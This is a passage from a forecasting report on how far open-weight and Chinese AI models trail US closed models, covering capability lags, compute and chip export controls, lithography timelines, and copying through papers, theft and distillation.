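All of these lags start on the day a closed model became public, but its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Open-weight developers also wait before releasing their models, though probably for less time because they do less safety testing.

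The training lag, or the time between the dates when the two models finished training, equals the release lag plus the closed developer's wait before release, minus the open-weight developer's wait. Raschka measured a release lag of 95 days for Kimi K3. If the closed developer had waited 114 days and Moonshot 30 (an invented figure), the training lag would have been 179 days, almost twice the release lag.

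This affects the level of the lag more than its trend. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long waits before release are not new, so the waits can't explain why catch-up times have fallen. But if closed labs started holding models back longer, say for a year, open models would appear to catch up even if nothing had changed inside the labs.

### Turning a lag into a gap

When the best closed models improve steadily, the capability gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. At 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lag means a gap of 15 × 4/12, or 5 points. At 30 points a year, the same lag means a gap of 10 points.

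The lag stays at four months in both cases, but people using open models would notice a large difference. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, the open model can handle tasks half as long as the leader can in the slower world, and only a quarter as long in the faster one. The gap in task length is wider in the faster world even though open-weight developers there have doubled their own pace, which they had to do to stay four months behind.

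Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar conversion with task lengths. It estimates a lag of 4.4 months and finds that the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model should therefore manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. The ratio would be 2.1 with a doubling time of four months, which scaling01 uses for software engineering.

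Epoch AI reports a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, but at the 14 points a year it had measured, four months are worth less than 5 points. Most of the difference comes from the generous rule, which shortens the lag but doesn't affect the gap, because Epoch calculated the gap from central scores. Under the strict rule the lag is six months, which is worth 7 points, the lower end of Epoch's interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap. The numbers can be explained without a sudden acceleration. Scores rose by 5.2 points from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, still about 14 points a year.

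Progress has been faster since then. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, a pace of about 27 points a year. The choice of end point may exaggerate that pace, since Fable 5.2 was above the existing trend, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, discusses a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that shows Anthropic's models gaining 29 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that continued into 2026, argues that OpenAI's progress has sped up only once, in 2024, and Anthropic's only once, in late 2025, each time by a factor of about two. If that is right, a pace near 30 points a year could last without accelerating further.

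The recent figures suggest that the lag can shorten while the gap widens. Raschka's release-day lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla puts the ECI gap at 5 points on September 1. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, as it does on Raschka's index, it would score about 166, 8 points below Fable 5.2. The gap may be larger, because Kimi K3 did worse on the ECI than on Artificial Analysis's main index.

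Faster progress also makes the 4-point rule for Question B harder to meet. At 15 points a year, open models can be up to 3.2 months behind and still meet it, but at 30 points a year the limit falls to 1.6 months.

The lags so far all look backward. A forward-looking lag, the time until open models reach today's closed frontier, requires a forecast, and it will be longer than the backward-looking lag if open models are improving more slowly than closed ones. In July, scaling01's trend lines put Chinese models 6 months behind looking backward, but 11 months behind, with a range of about 9 to 14, when measured forward to the date they would match Mythos Preview. The 11-month estimate may have been too pessimistic, because by November 4, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 only about a point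 below Mythos Preview.

### Which measure to use

The capability gap between open-weight models and the leading models is the measure to use for judging who is ahead on a given date. Predicting when a particular ability will spread requires an estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up, based on tests of that ability.

| Question | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Who leads at the end of 2036? | The ECI gap, averaged over several months |
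| Is the closed labs' advantage growing? | The gap on the same index at regular dates, alongside the pace of progress |
| Are open-weight developers catching up faster? | The release-day lag for a series of models on one unchanged index |
| How long do defenders have before attackers can download a new ability? | The lag on private tests of that ability, ending on the day the weights appear |
| How dated is the best model a company can run itself? | The lag counted back from today, on tasks like the company's own |
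| How far behind are the labs in research? | The lag between the ends of training, with a wide range for the unknown dates |

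## Estimating the lead from chips and money

The usual argument that US labs will stay ahead until 2036 is that chips and money reinforce each other. A lab with more chips can do larger training runs, test more research ideas and serve more paying users. Revenue from those users, along with investment made in the hope of more revenue, pays for the next chips. Anthropic adds that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas, so a lab that is short of chips can't catch up through better ideas alone. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that compute also limits how many AI workers a country can run. With about ten times China's compute, the US could run about ten times as many, even if both countries' models were equally good.

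We can convert a compute ratio into a rough lead in time. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the growth in compute for a frontier training run at a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If everyone's compute grows at that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can do a run of any given size log 10 / log 4.2, or 1.6, years after the leader. The delay is 13 months for a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute and 27 months for one with a twenty-fifth.

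Chinese open-weight models trail by much less than that on most general indexes. Training efficiency and distillation probably explain a good part of the difference. It is safer to treat a lead calculated from chips as the lead US labs would have if nobody could copy them.

### What the leaders spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. For the full year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but the gap with China is still large. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. That is about $18 billion a year, or a twelfth of Amazon's budget. McGuire estimated that US cloud companies were spending seven times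 as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times as much by 2027.

Five US companies (those four and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The two labs' revenue and funding have grown fast enough for them to add compute faster than the world as a whole, according to the essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

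The number of operations in a frontier training run gives a rough estimate of its cost. The Centre for Future Generations sets its threshold for a powerful model at 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 700 million chip-hours and cost about $1.4 billion, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. A lab with 100,000 H100s could finish in under ten months, while one with 10,000 would need about eight years.

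People often confuse the cost of a final training run with a lab's total spending. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the *AI 2027* scenario, cites early reports that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model for $6 million, and later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion.

The US lead in compute is evidence that the leader will be American. It is much weaker evidence that the leader will keep its model weights private, since two of the biggest spenders, Amazon and Meta, also publish weights.

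### Three to one or forty-nine to one

Published estimates of the US advantage over China differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips, estimating that the US would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. CSIS acknowledges that this understates the gap because the US has better chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* compares total computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* compares only the computing power that each country's companies own. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares only the computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026.

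| Estimate | US to China | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | 3 to 1 | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Advanced chips suitable for AI, 2024 |
| AI Frontiers | 9–12 to 1 | Total compute, 2026 |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Over 20 to 1 | Compute owned, projected for 2026 |
| IFP | 21–49 to 1 | Compute made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling |

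IFP's range is wide because newer Nvidia chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is much faster but less precise than using 8-bit numbers. The ratio is 49 if US companies make full use of 4-bit calculation and 21 if they don't.

China can use more compute than it owns. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented and smuggled chips and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's compute. If the US share is still near 75 percent, the US has six times as much. A figure that includes rented chips seems more useful for forecasting which country can train the best model, since a model trained on rented chips is just as good.

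The compute ratio between leading labs can also differ from the ratio between countries. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, which probably had the most compute of any US company, held about 15 percent of the world's total, OpenAI 5–10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its 15 percent share, or 10 percent of the world's compute, into one national project, while the leading US project has 15–20 percent. The fivefold US advantage between countries then shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between single projects, which is the comparison that matters for training. China hasn't set up such a project, but the calculation shows how much a government could narrow the gap by pooling existing chips.

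### How the export controls work

An AI chip needs *logic*, which does the calculations, and memory to supply it with data. Manufacturers make both by photolithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on the chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and have more than 100,000 components each. An older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), focuses light through a layer of very pure water. A factory can use immersion DUV to make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation by exposing each wafer several times. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began producing that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips.

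The memory beside the logic is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with thousands of connections to the logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it. Without enough HBM, the logic is idle much of the time for lack of data.

The US has restricted every one of these. It pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of any AI chip as good as Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020. It tightened the rules in 2023 and added HBM in December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment.

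In December 2025 the Trump administration partly reversed course and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. The rules that followed in January allow Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as US customers do, which AI Frontiers says could mean 2 million chips. IFP had estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the US advantage over China in compute made in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Sales have not reached that scale. Licences reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips, and Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the conditions have made selling Nvidia's best hardware in China commercially unviable.

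### Where Anthropic's figures come from

Anthropic's case that China can't replace US chips rests largely on an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce chips with 4 percent of the total computing performance of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those figures match McGuire's, which come from the two companies' published plans. McGuire multiplied each chip's performance by the number of chips he expected each company to make.

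The 4 and 2 percent figures come from McGuire's high case for Huawei, in which it makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. With half as many chips, already at the high end of public estimates, Huawei's share is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. So Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, used the estimate more favorable to Huawei. The share falls even though he assumes Huawei doubles production, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. He expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027.

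Epoch AI later did a similar calculation with more detail on memory. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. By rated performance, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's total. At the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6 percent.

About 430,000 of the chips in Huawei's 2026 output use foreign HBM that the company had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

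Comparing only Nvidia and Huawei leaves out chips from Google and Amazon in the US and from Cambricon, Alibaba and others in China. Calculation speed also overstates Nvidia's lead for some work. Running a model for users often depends more on memory bandwidth, which is how fast memory delivers data, and by that measure Epoch estimates Huawei's 2028 output at 3.2 percent of Nvidia's. At an assumed price of $20,000, the better of Huawei's 2026 chips gives about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Nvidia's lead in total output is very large by either measure, but Chinese companies should find it easier to run models than to train them.

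The 11-fold US advantage is harder to trace. Anthropic credits it only to "one study" and says it depends on tighter restrictions. It falls within AI Frontiers' range of 9 to 12, but that range describes the present. IFP estimates an advantage of at least 21-fold in a world with no exports or smuggling. Until someone identifies the method behind the 11-fold figure, it is better to use one of the estimates whose assumptions are known.

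### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing during export, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by their likely sales. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

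These estimates share a weakness because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch allowed for a detection rate from 10 to 80 percent. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

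Renting is simpler and mostly legal. US export law covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them, so a Chinese company can use Nvidia's newest chips in another country's data center even though it can't buy them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. China therefore has access to more compute than its chip production suggests, but the rented compute is easier to cut off because the chips are outside China.

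The AI Futures Project argued in *Why America Wins* that enforcement would decide how long the US lead lasts. It expected a slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement was weak, and the US to stay ahead to 2035 and beyond if enforcement was strong. Epoch AI's newer figures suggest that the weak-enforcement forecast is too pessimistic for the US, at least for chips. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

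### When China could make its own machines

For a forecast to 2036, the date when China can make its own lithography machines matters more than Huawei's output next year. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) estimates when those machines will produce chips on a large commercial scale, based on how long ASML and its customers took to reach that point. It uses this milestone because a prototype can exist for a decade before a factory can rely on it.

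The forecast uses two methods to estimate when China could make 7-nanometre chips with its own DUV machines. The first compares whole industries. It took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when China's oldest lithography company, SMEE, started, gives 2032. Counting instead from each side's first machine of an early DUV type gives 2038. The second method compares machines, and treats China's best DUV prototype in 2025 as roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took 8 years after 2007 to build a machine capable of 7 nanometres, and TSMC took 11 to start production. Adding these to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The same two methods give 2037 to 2044 for EUV.

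These dates are based on a single company's history, and China has a head start. Its engineers know which approaches worked, have hired former ASML staff, and can take apart imported machines. They also have generous state funding and increasingly capable AI. But ASML had the world's best optics and laser companies as suppliers, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it before EUV was profitable. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, have mostly avoided domestic machines when they could get ASML's.

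News since June points towards the early end of the DUV range. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a report that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. China's EUV prototype still hasn't produced any chips.

In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80 percent chance that a Chinese firm would market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033 (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). This looks much more optimistic than the other EUV forecast, but they could both be right, because a company can market a machine long before a factory makes millions of chips with it. Large-scale Chinese EUV production before the end of 2036 looks unlikely, while 7-nanometre production on Chinese DUV machines has roughly an even chance.

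Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic without using EUV, so that two layers of older transistors match the density of one much newer layer. The bonding tools are mostly outside the export controls. The difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of small phone chips have no defects. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of large AI dies would work, and only about 1 percent of two-die stacks. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack denser layers.

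### Power and finance

The US could run short of electricity before it runs short of chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, reports that a typical new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008. Data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent. China's abundant, cheap power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but for now it can't make up for the chips China lacks. The AI Futures Project expected energy to matter little in 2027 and 2028 but thought a later takeoff would favour China.

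Money could run out sooner. AI chips have stayed useful for frontier training for about four years, according to IFP, so the US has to keep buying new ones to hold its lead. Suppose the four companies spend about $365 billion, half of their 2026 spending, on chips that last four years. They would have to earn about $91 billion a year from those chips to cover the purchase price, before paying for power, buildings or staff.

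The labs also can't keep growing at their recent rate for long. If a lab's compute tripled every year while the world's doubled, a 10 percent share would become 50 percent in four years. After that, the lab could grow only as fast as the world's chip production. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would take dramatic economic changes.

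A funding crisis would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep paying rent on their chips, more than Google and Meta, which own their chips and have other businesses. The chips would stay where they are, so a crash might change which US company leads without giving China the lead. A slump lasting four or five years would be a greater threat to the US lead, because the existing chips would age while Chinese companies, with state support, kept building.

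### Concentrated by which measure?

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. If participant *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the market, written as a fraction, then

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800.

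Suppose ten labs each release a tenth of the world's frontier models. Each lab adds 10,000 × 0.1², or 100, to the index, so the total is 1,000 and the market looks competitive. If five of the labs are American and five are Chinese, grouping the same labs by country gives each country half the models. Each country then adds 10,000 × 0.5², or 2,500, and the index rises to 5,000.

The real figures show the same contrast. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter, equivalent to nine equal providers. For frontier models produced in 2025, the index by developer is about 490, equivalent to 20 equal developers. By country, it is 5,539, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries, but this figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. In 2025, Chinese organisations produced 79 of 164 frontier models and US organisations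 produced 68. Those two shares alone put the national index for that year at about 4,000.

The index shows whether a market has many participants of similar size, whereas Question B is about who leads. A high index by nationality is not evidence that the US dominates, because the index would be the same if the two countries swapped shares. The low index by developer also does not refute the claim that a few US labs lead, because a minor model counts as much as the best one.

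The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, is more revealing further up the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one chip, scores 8,100 because TSMC does 90 percent of it. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines score 10,000, the maximum. These bottlenecks hold China back, but the companies that supply these products are mostly Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch. Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, so a war or blockade there could also cut off the US labs' supply.

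China controls a bottleneck of its own in gallium, a metal used in chips. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply and banned exports to the US in 2024. The danger is having no gallium at all, because, as Akimitsu points out, the price hardly matters. If gallium were 0.1 percent of a product's cost (an invented figure), a tenfold price rise would add less than 1 percent to that cost.

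### Signs of a shrinking or growing lead

On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. For Huawei to reach half of Nvidia's output by 2036, its growth factor over the decade would have to be 12.5 times Nvidia's. If Nvidia doubled its output every year, Huawei would have to multiply its own by about 2.6 each year.

Huawei is unlikely to narrow Nvidia's lead in chip output before 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to roughly double each year until 2028, reaching nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12–18 million in 2030, also roughly doubling its output each year from 2026. Even then, the ratio between the two companies' output would hold steady unless Nvidia's growth slowed. Two consecutive years of falling US capital spending would therefore be a stronger sign of a shrinking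 lead than another production record from Huawei.

In China, the number of domestic DUV machines that factories use to make advanced chips will be more informative than announcements of new prototypes. In Epoch's model, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, goes from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Beating that schedule would be another early sign of progress, as would mass production of a stacked Huawei AI chip by 2030.

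The lead would probably grow if the US and its allies stopped all sales of immersion DUV machines to China, which IFP considers the best long-term measure, or if the US limited chip rentals as well as chip sales. Large exports of H200 chips would shrink it quickly. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, adds that chip supply can't expand quickly enough to meet demand, so each chip sold to China is one that US companies don't get.

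Forecasters should also track how much compute the largest project in each country has. If Beijing pooled Chinese companies' chips while US compute stayed divided among rival labs, the leading US lab's advantage could shrink within a year, even if each country's total stayed the same.

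## Judging how fast rivals can copy the leaders

Estimates based on chips alone overstate a leader's head start if rivals can skip part of its work, and they usually can. They read its papers, hire its staff, steal its secrets, train on its models' outputs, or learn from a release that something is possible.

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. As Epoch AI explained in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a lab with ten times its rival's compute keeps that advantage if both benefit equally from the same idea.

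### Papers, people and proof that it works

A paper can give a rival the design of a model, but not the chips, data or practical skill to train it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses two designs that the company had already published. One reduces the memory and calculation that long inputs require, and the other lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. US labs can use published designs too, so publication may help leaders as much as followers. Leaders can publish less, but the AI Futures Project points out that rivals also learn a lot by talking to a released model and reading its documentation.

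An important training method may take only a sentence or two to explain, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research center at Georgetown University. Researchers often take such knowledge with them when they change jobs, though their new employer still needs the compute to use it. Higher pay also draws researchers to the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. A government could isolate researchers on a secure base to stop leaks, but the AI Futures Project expects that many would quit.

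Of the ways rivals can catch up, independent discovery is the hardest for leaders to prevent. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. Going by Epoch's rough figures, DeepSeek probably trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1.

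A release shows rivals which research direction is worth funding, but they still have to work out the details by experiment and then train a model, which might take three months. If followers avoid many failed experiments, they should be able to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI found that spending at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, fits this pattern but spending at Z.ai does not. Both companies still use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. A leader could stop rivals from learning this way only by keeping the new ability secret, which is difficult for a company that wants to sell it.

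### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities without the months of research or the cost of training. The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, so Toner thinks stealing them unnoticed is difficult but possible. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the weights don't show how to build the next one. Training methods take up little space and are easy to steal, but they are useless without the compute to apply them.

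Toner lists three known thefts. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, guilty of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. None of these thefts involved the weights of a frontier model, but the same weak security would matter far more if a lab had a superhuman AI researcher that could be stolen. Labs could make many security improvements immediately, but keeping out the most sophisticated attackers would take years of investment.

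### What distillation transfers

Distillation lets a follower train its model on a stronger model's answers. A Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. Labs also distil their own models, as Google does to make its small, cheap Gemini Flash models.

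According to Lambert's post *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), distillation helps most during supervised fine-tuning, when a developer trains a pretrained model on examples of good answers. A typical set has about a million prompts. A long stretch of reinforcement learning follows, where Lambert thinks using the strongest closed models to grade a model's attempts would cost too much and help too little. Distillation should therefore matter less as developers get more of their results from reinforcement learning.

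DeepSeek's tests with its R1 model show how much ability distillation can transfer. On AIME, a maths competition for US school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent. After training on R1's answers, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 percent.

Leading labs can look for suspicious patterns of use, verify customers, share information with other labs, or withhold their best models from the public. Toner warns that stricter checks also block legitimate customers. The US government has promised to help, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that its plan will worry Chinese labs much.

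### The accusations and the answers

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek in January 2025, after it released R1. The most detailed accusation came a year later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that technical data from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

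In April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot specifically of doing this. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs.

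By September OpenAI itself was accusing people working for Moonshot of being behind the core of a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. It said the campaign had involved 15,000 suspicious users by late July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no evidence for the link to Moonshot. The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

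Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some independent researchers also defended Moonshot, citing the lack of evidence and Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

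Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models. It is harder to tell how much they gain from it.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. US security agencies treat it as the core of the Chinese companies' efforts, not just a supplement, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic said only that the companies' advances depended on it "in significant part". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese progress would continue without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback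 if labs lost access, with independent labs suffering most. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor but says that public information can't show how much it contributes.

The amount of data each company collected is a rough guide to how much it could have gained. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have produced 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. If the other companies' exchanges were similar in length, Moonshot would have received about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore had enough to make a real difference to fine-tuning, but the traffic Anthropic found is a much weaker explanation for DeepSeek's progress.

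Release dates also affect how much distillation could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, only weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Lambert concludes that distillation from Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspects that Moonshot distilled largely from Fable but says this is far from a full explanation of the model. The activity OpenAI reported peaked in late July, so most of it came too late to explain Kimi K3's launch scores, but it could have helped Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October.

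Kimi K3 did much worse than the leaders on independent tests of hacking and maths. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* treats this as a possible sign of distillation, but training heavily on popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach broad frontier ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, a fully open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

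### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 173 days later, on 27 January 2026, after training it with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The two models scored 150.0 and 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with uncertainty ranges that mostly overlap. Moonshot reached nearly the same score with about 1/11 of the compute.

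Some of that saving would have come without a leader's secrets, because training methods improve every year. How fast they improve is disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 60 a year, while others in the discussion consider factors of 3 and 16. If the factor is 3, general progress over 173 days cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3^(173/365), or about 1.7. Dividing the total saving of 11.4 by 1.7 leaves a factor of 6.8 that general progress doesn't explain.

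| Assumed progress per year | Saving in 173 days | Saving left to explain | General progress's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 6.8 times | 21% |
| 16 times | 3.7 times | 3.1 times | 54% |
| 60 times | 7.0 times | 1.6 times | 80% |

(The shares use logarithms because the savings multiply.)

The 3-times row probably understates general progress, because estimates based on pretraining leave out improvements at later stages, including some that don't depend on copying. The higher rates probably overstate it, because they come from models that matched earlier ones cheaply, and some of those models' developers may have distilled. The third column includes Moonshot's own engineering and the small difference in score, as well as copying. Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, not GPT-5.

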